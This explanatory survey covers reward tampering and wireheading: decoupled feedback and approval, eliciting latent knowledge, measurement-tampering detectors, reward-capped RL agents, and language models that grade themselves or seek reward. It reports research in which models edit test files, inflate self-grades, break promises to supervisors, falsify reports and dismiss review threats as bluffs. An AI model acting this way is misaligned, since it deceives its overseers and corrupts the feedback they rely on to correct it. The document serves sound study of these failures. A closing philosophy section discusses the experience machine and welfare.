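In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower inflates every reading that the robot takes there, the robot has no other reading to check them against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen about the reward for showering.

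Suppose several observers rate the goal area from different rooms. The correct rating is 1 if the area contains a diamond and 0 if it doesn't, but a corrupt observer may give the wrong rating. The agent knows only the maximum number of observers that could be corrupt.

| Ratings | Most that could be corrupt | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | Nothing, since either observer could be wrong |
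| 1, 1 | 1 | There is a diamond, since at least one observer is honest |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | There is a diamond, and the third observer is corrupt |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Nothing, since the first two could both be wrong |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | There is a diamond, and the last two observers are corrupt |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Nothing, since all three could be wrong |

If three observers all give a 1 and at most one could be corrupt, the agent can conclude that there is a diamond, but not that all three observers are honest. One of them may be corrupt and just happened to be right this time.

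The general result covers cases where at most $q$ states are corrupt. An agent that can get from any state to any other can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. The average regret of an agent that treats reward as evidence then falls to zero over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's reward can be observed from only one state, so the condition is met only if there is no corruption or the agent knows that every state is safe.

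The agent can't learn the limit $q$ from the ratings, so someone has to supply it. Extra observers help only if they don't all fail together. If they all watch the same monitor, and Tim tapes a picture to the camera that feeds it, they will all give a 1. An agent that believes at most one can be wrong will then be certain there is a diamond when there isn't. No agent can distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt.

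Everitt and colleagues think a limit on corrupt states is natural for faulty sensors, because such faults depend on where the agent is. It suits an irrational or biased supervisor less well, since the same bias may affect every rating. They also compare sources of feedback. An agent can hear stories about human values almost anywhere, and designers can evaluate its behaviour in a lab they have made safe. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about states within easy reach. In one of their examples, an agent misperceives a person's actions in a single state and concludes that the person likes it there. It gets no relevant evidence anywhere else, so it stays in that state forever.

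### Asking about an action not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to individual actions. A supervisor scores how much they approve of an action, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to maximise only the next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and uses the score to learn only about the scored action.

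Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the agent asks the supervisor to score the action it takes, it sees a 1 for working and a 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that it asks about an action drawn independently of the one it takes, and that it tampers half the time. Half of all scores then go up by 10, whichever action it asked about. Working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, the same difference of 1 as there would be without tampering. The errors no longer favour tampering, although many of the scores are still wrong and the method doesn't detect tampering.

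Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a method that adjusts the policy directly, the average update is the same as it would be with honest approval. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asked about, and they concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to scores for tampering itself. If the agent tampers half the time, the average score is 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so the agent learns to tamper. If it tampers only 5% of the time, the average score for tampering falls to 0.5, and the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling often succeeds in such cases when tampering is rare, but they haven't proved it. If tampering replaced every score with the same number, the agent couldn't learn anything from the scores.

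They tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where an agent can change its feedback by pushing blocks. The agent had to gather small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
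|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning from secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and making the agent short-sighted. Without decoupling, these agents mostly gathered apples, and tampered when their route took them past a block. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, the rate fell to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident.

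The researchers trained the network that produced the approval scores on the true rewards, so the experiment assumes a supervisor with good judgement. A human supervisor would have a harder job, because they would have to score actions without seeing the consequences. The researchers also tried penalising a standard agent whenever a trained detector reported tampering, but this didn't reduce tampering. Kumar and colleagues left tampering meters out of REALab, because including them would mean assuming that human supervisors can always detect tampering if they try hard enough.

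### What the model knows and the camera doesn't show

Even if the cameras show the same thing with or without tampering, the agent's model of the world may differ between the two cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions with good predicted results, some of which would tamper with the cameras. Suppose a camera will show a diamond in a vault whether the diamond is there or a thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict what the camera will show in the second case, the model may have to work out that the picture is there. The model then contains information that no one can get from the camera, and the problem is how to extract it.

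The obvious approach is to train the model on questions whose answers people know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, as summarised in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), describes two things the model might learn to do. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have. If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, perfect versions of both score 1,000. If people get ten wrong, the human simulator still scores 1,000 but the direct translator scores 990, so training favours the human simulator. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, even if the mistakes are removed, training favours neither. When a picture replaces the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

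Looking inside the model is also difficult. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The network may have no part that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is in the vault". As with belief-based rewards, the model may also not track a diamond that never affects the cameras, so there would be no knowledge to elicit.

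### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows, because failed attempts can leave evidence. If two cameras watch a diamond and an AI hacks only one, the pictures disagree. If the AI honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty vault. A detector could learn the signs of tampering from failed tampering, then look for them in cases where all the measurements agree.

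The researchers built four datasets to test this. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, they may not, and the detector isn't told whether the outcome occurred. An example where every measurement is positive is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it didn't. The detector's score (AUROC) is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

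The diamond dataset consists of short Python programs. In each, a vault starts with a diamond, and a protector and a robber then run code that may change its contents. The program measures the vault's greatest shine and hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has changed the functions that report the shine and the contents. The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 10% are fake positives and 15% have measurements that disagree.

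Roger and colleagues first trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. They trained one probe to separate untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, and it scored 0.93 on examples where all the measurements were positive. They trained another to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, hoping that fake positives would look stranger than real ones, and it scored 0.91.

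A third method retrained the whole model on the individual measurements but left out the overall verdict for the untrusted positives. Leaving it out was meant to stop the verdict from depending on signs of tampering, and the method scored 0.89. A simpler version scored 0.90, so the method probably works for some other reason.

The other datasets were harder.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | Result |
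|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | The probe trained on conflicting measurements did best but was far from perfect |
| Texts revised under a list of conditions | Positive emotions, predictions and film references | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of one trained on the true answers |
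| Correctness of a program | Whether the program passes each test | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The results for revised texts and program correctness make sense, because those datasets contain no clear traces of failed tampering. A program that passes some tests and fails others may just contain an honest mistake. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods came close to the performance of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that none did.

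The researchers also replaced the Python keywords and symbols with random letters, which hardly changed the results. This hints that the methods relied on patterns in the examples rather than the model's knowledge of Python. A score of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that a probe can read a model's knowledge of whether the diamond is there. They also created the tampering by hand, so no agent had to understand it well enough to carry it out.

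Using a detector as a filter also requires a cutoff. The researchers estimated one from the unlabelled scores, aiming to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But a filter that looks for signs of attempted tampering could penalise the wrong agent. If a thief tries to hack the cameras and an AI stops him, the measurements are accurate, but the attempt may have left evidence. Roger and colleagues recognise that their approach can't distinguish this from successful tampering.

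### Work in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tests whether researchers can extract what a language model knows but doesn't report. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes several examples. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, then compared prompting with methods that read the model's internal activity. Another group evaluated ways to detect lies and elicit honest answers from dishonest models. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) argue for testing on censored language models because they withhold real knowledge, not a secret that researchers implanted.

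Ryd and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success in that overview. They studied models that perform below their ability, including some that do well only when given a password. They recovered almost all of the hidden performance by training these models on annotated examples from a weaker model, then using reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the judge. A weak judge can often tell good work from bad, but a judge that sees only the picture has no basis for telling a real diamond from a fake, so detecting a doctored camera may be harder.

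*MechELK* (2026) sets up tests of a method that reads the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test uses 1,200 factual questions and models trained to give wrong answers while they still represent the right ones internally. The researchers know the right answers, so they can check whether the method works. No one could check it this way for a diamond that people can see only through a camera.

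*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to elicit this knowledge without reading the network's internal activity. During training, the model learns from evaluators of different quality and is told how good each one is. After training, the designers ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. If better evaluators notice pictures that weaker ones miss, the model might learn to report a picture that no human evaluator would notice. But it might instead learn only to imitate a slightly more careful person, who would still be fooled by a good enough picture.

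## What trained systems do when reward can be tampered with

A perfect reward maximiser tampers whenever tampering yields more reward than doing the task. Trained agents are far from perfect maximisers, so finding out what they do when they can tamper requires experiments.

### A reward with a ceiling

One idea for making tampering unattractive is to cap the total reward an agent can receive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests this on small agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with higher rewards for getting there sooner.

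The agent also gets a "satiation" reward based on three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until the right event relieves it. The agent's drive $D_t$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its reward is the fall in drive at each step:

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Over an episode these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

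Some agents also have a reset action that sets all three needs to zero, which is reward-input tampering. Resetting on the first step gives the full reward of 0.75. If each need then grows to 0.1, the agent loses $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$ as they grow, and a second reset only recovers that amount.

The table shows how many training runs ended with an agent that reliably did the task. Normalisation is an option in PPO that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

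| Task and setting | Solved without the reset action | Solved with the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, normalisation on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, normalisation off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, normalisation on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, normalisation off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, a second task with a key and a locked door | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

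Across all DoorKey runs, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it.

An agent that maximised this reward would still have reached the goal, because an agent that doesn't reach it can't earn more than 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, resetting once or twice and then going to the goal earned at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. In a simplified grid with slow-growing needs, the reset action added only 0.012 to what a perfect planner could earn. Yet having the action stopped nearly every trained agent from learning the task.

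The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they didn't simply become addicted to resetting. They reset on 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when needs grew fast, compared with 14% for a random agent. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. All but one of the 80 agents had reached the goal at some point, mostly by chance, and few had started to learn the way there. The paper's untested explanation is that a nearly random agent resets often enough to keep its needs low. Such an agent would already collect most of the 0.75, and the rare reward for reaching the goal would have little influence on what it learns.

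The satiation reward helped when agents couldn't tamper with it. With slow-growing needs and normalisation on, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in 20 with the satiation reward added, and in 1 when they could also reset it. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised that to 3, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. The paper's hypothesis was that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and solve the task in only 3 runs. This was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23 fixed in advance, that the results didn't support. All the runs used one algorithm in two small grid tasks, so they don't show what penalty would work in other systems.

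Agents without the reset action sometimes gamed the satiation reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up doing this. The strategy scored poorly even on the satiation reward, because it left the other two needs unrelieved. At a slightly faster growth rate, agents that used it averaged a discounted return of −0.94. In KeyCorridor, agents also did the same early in training, but almost all of them stopped.

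In both exploits, training settled on behaviour that earned less reward than doing the task. The arguments about ideal agents don't predict this.

### Models that grade themselves

A language model can raise its reward much more directly if the reward comes from its own judgement. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions.

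- In "Control", an external score for the answer is the reward.
- In "Honest", the model also grades its own answer, but the external score is still the reward.
- In "Selfgrade", the model's own grade is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controls. On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20.

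Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and near zero or negative when it didn't. Cutting the link between grade and reward removed the inflation on film reviews but only about two-fifths of it on summaries. Some of the remaining inflation may come from how the summaries were scored. The external score measures overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low, and a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily overconfident.

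A model in the Selfgrade condition can both work honestly and tamper, because it writes an answer and then grades it. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering yields more reward treats the two as alternatives, as does Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box. A grade of 1 brings the same reward whether the answer is good or nonsense, so it's unsurprising that Llama mostly abandoned the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward that add up. But accuracy brought no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that training didn't remove a skill Mistral already had.

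The experiment shows that 500 rounds of ordinary training are enough for a model to learn to use its control over its own reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar behaviour in four small games with loopholes, one involving reward tampering and another self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic, studied whether a model that learns milder exploits will go on to tamper. *Satisfied, Not Solving* summarises the result as showing that language models trained in environments they can game can generalise to tampering with their own reward.

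### When the prompt permits the exploit

In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a broader study of reward hacking in production training. "Reward hacking" usually covers any exploit that earns unintended reward, so it includes gaming as well as tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Anthropic's researchers also used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that the exploit is acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the model could still learn the exploit.

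Suppose two copies of a model both edit a test file so that a broken program passes, and both get a reward of 1. One copy's prompt asks for a working program, and the other's allows any method of passing the tests. The update strengthens whatever led to the behaviour, which may differ between the copies even though the behaviour and reward are the same. The first copy may become more inclined to pursue a passing grade against the user's wishes, which could affect its conduct elsewhere, while the second may only become more inclined to do what the prompt allows.

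The prompt also affects whether the reward is genuine. If the designers say that any method will do, a reward for editing the test file matches their stated goal, even though it isn't evidence that the program works. Similarly, a tricked inspector's press of the button matched the goal of the lab that wanted him gone.

Permission in the prompt may hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. Earlier work had found that models trained on examples of bad conduct, such as insecure code written without any warning, also lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added inoculation prompts to three sets of such examples. In all three cases the trained models behaved well on the standard tests, but the misconduct returned when a test prompt repeated the inoculation prompt.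 It also returned with innocent prompts of a similar form, and even with prompts that had the opposite meaning.

The result with opposite prompts is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the models had learned to misbehave only when given permission. If they had, a prompt that withheld permission should have prevented the misbehavior. They seem to have learned to respond partly to the form of the prompt.

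Other remedies also left models prone to misbehave when prompts resembled the training examples. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. It gave them 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code. In another experiment, models could still misbehave in response to such cues after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

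These experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than to earn reward, so they don't directly test what happened at Anthropic. Training on a model's own outputs, or on examples that include reasoning, is closer to reinforcement learning. The hidden misconduct was generally rarer with these methods but didn't disappear. The Anthropic study also found that, after further training on human feedback, a model's misbehaviour depended on context. Changing the prompt can evidently alter what a model learns from the same reward, but passing standard tests is weak evidence that the model learned nothing harmful.

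### Whether models seek reward

As Turner points out, a model can learn an exploit without aiming at reward. To tell whether it is aiming at reward, researchers need to know what it would do if it believed something else earned reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards.

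Telling the model what the grader wants is unreliable because the model may not believe it or may realise it is being tested. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present a claim as fact.

Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like that style too. The documents therefore describe two parties with opposite preferences, such as the grader $G$ and the developer $D$. A second copy of the model reads documents with the preferences swapped. For a feature $f$, the measure is

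$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader wants it and the developer wants the opposite. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The models tested were saved copies, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to complete its coding task.

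| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completion and OpenAI's leaders to want honesty | Broke its promise when the preferences were swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

The researchers also measured three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared log-odds because a feature that already appears in almost every program can't become much more common. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to about 93%. Averaged over 14 tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those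 parties against each other, the results changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others.

To check the method, they applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tasks by changing the test files. In a test of short Python programs, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to change test files.

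This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. A small effect is also hard to interpret, since the documents may have failed to change what the model believed.

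*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post about the same series of models, describes a simpler test. The user asks for one kind of number, and a stray line in the prompt hints that another kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It also did so when the line used the word "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't following any conspicuous hint. It sometimes followed the hint even after reading that this would be misaligned and unwanted, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it decided the threat of review was a bluff.

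Models from other training runs also show awareness of how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. After the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

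Other results suggest that training does not always produce reward-seeking. The original Kimi K2.5 hardly responded to the grader's supposed preferences, and the early o3 checkpoint responded much less than the late one. The released version of o3, which had received safety training, followed the toy environment's hints less often than the late checkpoint did. People discussing that post disagreed about whether safety training had reduced reward-seeking or taught the model to recognise tests.

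Cheating doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. It may do this out of habit, without any representation of the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well when good work earns the most reward.

### What behaviour can't settle

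Changing a model's beliefs about the grader can show whether it cares about the task or about the grader's approval, but not why it wants approval. Suppose one model values approval for its own sake, while another wants to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both might break the promise 87% of the time when they believe the grader rewards doing so. They might behave differently only when the grader no longer has any power over them. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish the two.

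Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motives are at least comparably plausible. A model might also treat the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what its task really is. The invented documents make this less likely because they state that the developers want something else, but the model may still take the grader to be the better authority on the task.

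A commenter on the toy environment argued that its late checkpoint probably did want reward in the current episode, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal itself through such an obvious exploit. The post's author replied that exposure might do the model little harm, since developers rarely respond to this sort of cheating with enough retraining to remove a hidden goal. A model could also have learned to chase reward because doing so served another goal earlier in training, and might no longer think about that goal when it cheats. The author concluded of the checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is".

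Asking the model doesn't resolve this. When researchers tested the checkpoint on anything related to reward, it reasoned at length about what they wanted it to think they wanted, and its reasoning supported almost any interpretation.

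## Whether a tampered reward is as good for its recipient

A reward signal that misleads the designers may still be good for whoever receives it. Whether it is as good as a genuine one is a question about welfare, or how well life goes for the recipient. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question about people, using an imaginary machine that fools all of a person's senses.

### The experience machine

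Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine thought experiment in 1974 and revised it in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. You would stay in it for the rest of your life and not remember entering. Other people can have machines too, so you needn't stay outside to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

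Nozick's target was hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out his argument in two premises. Hedonism implies that entering the experience machine would be best for you, but entering would not be best for you, so hedonism is false. Bramble stresses that Nozick based the second premise on contact with reality, which he thought was important whether or not anyone desired it. Nozick's question about whether to enter was meant only to help readers see this.

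The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives people's preferences a larger role and treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people seem to care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. If something else explains their refusal better, the inference fails.

### Turning the choice around

A rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for free. About half of the students with a preference should therefore have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did.

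In 2010 Felipe De Brigard looked for the same bias by reversing Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's original question and a new one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences, and must now choose one of the two lives for good. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presented two more surveys, in which people chose for themselves.

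| Scenario | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original question (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already in a machine, with no details of real life (De Brigard) | 24 | 46% |
| Already in a machine, and really in a maximum security prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already in a machine, and really a rich artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
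| Boris, with equally happy lives (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Own choice, with a more enjoyable life in the machine (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, but family and friends have all entered their own machines (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

People were more likely to choose reality when they started there (84%) than when they started in a machine with no details of their real life (54%). The average is 69%, and the starting point moved the figure by 15 percentage points in either direction, but this is a rough estimate because the groups and the wording differed. With 24 students per version, De Brigard's figures near 50% could also easily be wrong by 20 points.

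The prison version is weak evidence of status quo bias, since someone who values reality can still prefer a comfortable illusion to prison. The Monaco version is more surprising, because half the students turned down a real life that sounds better than most people's. But leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone they knew, and Basil Smith argued that this loss makes status quo bias look larger than it is.

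Weijers estimates how much each difference between Nozick's question and the question about Boris raised the share choosing the machine. Removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work, added about 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger added about 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change targets status quo bias alone, although choosing for someone else may also weaken it.

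Many people who chose the machine for Boris may not be hedonists. Rowland points out that they may value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. When he made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's form had no box for "equally good", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Rowland answers that only one of the 73 said they would have used such a box, and that people who were indifferent should have split evenly. But even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters loses nothing by choosing reality, and has a 5% chance of gaining something. The survey therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but doesn't show how much. The first survey about Boris suggests that about half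 of people would give up reality for a much more enjoyable life.

Relationships also mattered in the 2018 surveys, where the share choosing the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends had already entered machines of their own. This could mean that people value real contact with particular people more than reality in general. But a hedonist would also predict a rise, because life outside is lonelier once family and friends have gone.

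### Same feelings, different lives

Surveys can't settle what is good for a person, and the main theories of welfare disagree about cases where two people have the same experiences. Shelly Kagan describes a successful businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him. A second businessman has the same experiences, but everyone around him only pretends to love or respect him, for their own gain. The second businessman is in the same position as an agent whose reward someone else has tampered with.

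According to hedonism, the two men are equally well off. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, defines the theory as the claim that people with exactly the same pleasures must have the same welfare. He supports it with the example of Silvio, who has a symptomless cancer and dies in a car accident before learning of it. Silvio's life seems to have gone no worse for him than if he had never had the cancer.

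The deceived businessman's life seems worse, which is the obvious objection to hedonism. Hedonists can try to explain this judgement away. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honest relationships were harder to deceive and so had more descendants. We would then have inherited this concern even if honesty did nothing for our welfare in itself. Bramble asks which judgements about welfare would survive such an explanation. Evolution presumably also shaped our judgement that pleasure is good, so the explanation may undermine hedonism too.

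On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A man who wants his family to love him, and is deceived into thinking they do, is therefore worse off even if he never finds out. The theory also implies that someone who wants to spend life in an experience machine would be better off inside, which Nozick would deny. A desire theorist can accept this implication, because it isn't obvious what mistake a person is making if they understand exactly what the machine does and still want to enter.

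Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The deceived man lacks some of these. Many people object that something can't benefit or harm a person without affecting their experiences. A defender can reply that people don't apply this principle consistently. Weijers finds that people without philosophical training answer confidently when asked whether an event they never experience can make their lives go worse, but often contradict themselves when asked about an insult behind their back.

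Fred Feldman proposes a version of hedonism that takes truth into account. On his truth-adjusted hedonism, pleasure in something false adds less to welfare than the same pleasure in something true. Berkovski writes the rule as

$$W = \begin{cases} I & \text{if the thing enjoyed is real,}\\ nI & \text{if it is not,}\end{cases}$$

where $W$ is what the pleasure adds to welfare, $I$ is its intensity and $n$ is a number between 0 and 1. If each businessman's pleasure in being loved has an intensity of 10 and $n$ is 0.2, it adds 10 to the first man's welfare and 2 to the second man's.

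Critics doubt that this is still hedonism, because welfare now depends on something other than pleasure. A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his adjustments abandon the idea that originally guided hedonism. But his theory still differs from an objective-list theory. If $I$ is 0, then $W$ is 0, so a real friendship that someone doesn't enjoy adds nothing to their welfare.

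Whether to discount a pleasure depends on what the person enjoys. In an example from Berkovski, a diner enjoys a cheesecake that a cook has made from chicken. There is no reason to discount the pleasure if the diner enjoys only the taste, which is real, but the pleasure rests on a falsehood if the diner enjoys eating cheesecake. The same applies to love. The table below compares a man deceived into believing he is loved with one who has the same inner states but really is loved.

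| The deceived man | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list that includes love | Truth-adjusted hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be loved and enjoys being loved, as he thinks | Equal | Worse off | Worse off | Worse off |
| Wants only to feel loved, but enjoys being loved, as he thinks | Equal | Equal | Worse off | Worse off |
| Wants only to feel loved and enjoys only the feeling | Equal | Equal | Worse off | Equal |

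Even someone who rejects ordinary hedonism may find nothing wrong with a tampered reward if the recipient cares only about the reward. If Tim could enjoy things, and enjoyed simply receiving a 1, he would be enjoying something that really happened. Truth-adjusted hedonism would discount his pleasure only if he enjoyed having delivered a diamond when he hadn't.

### The case for wireheading

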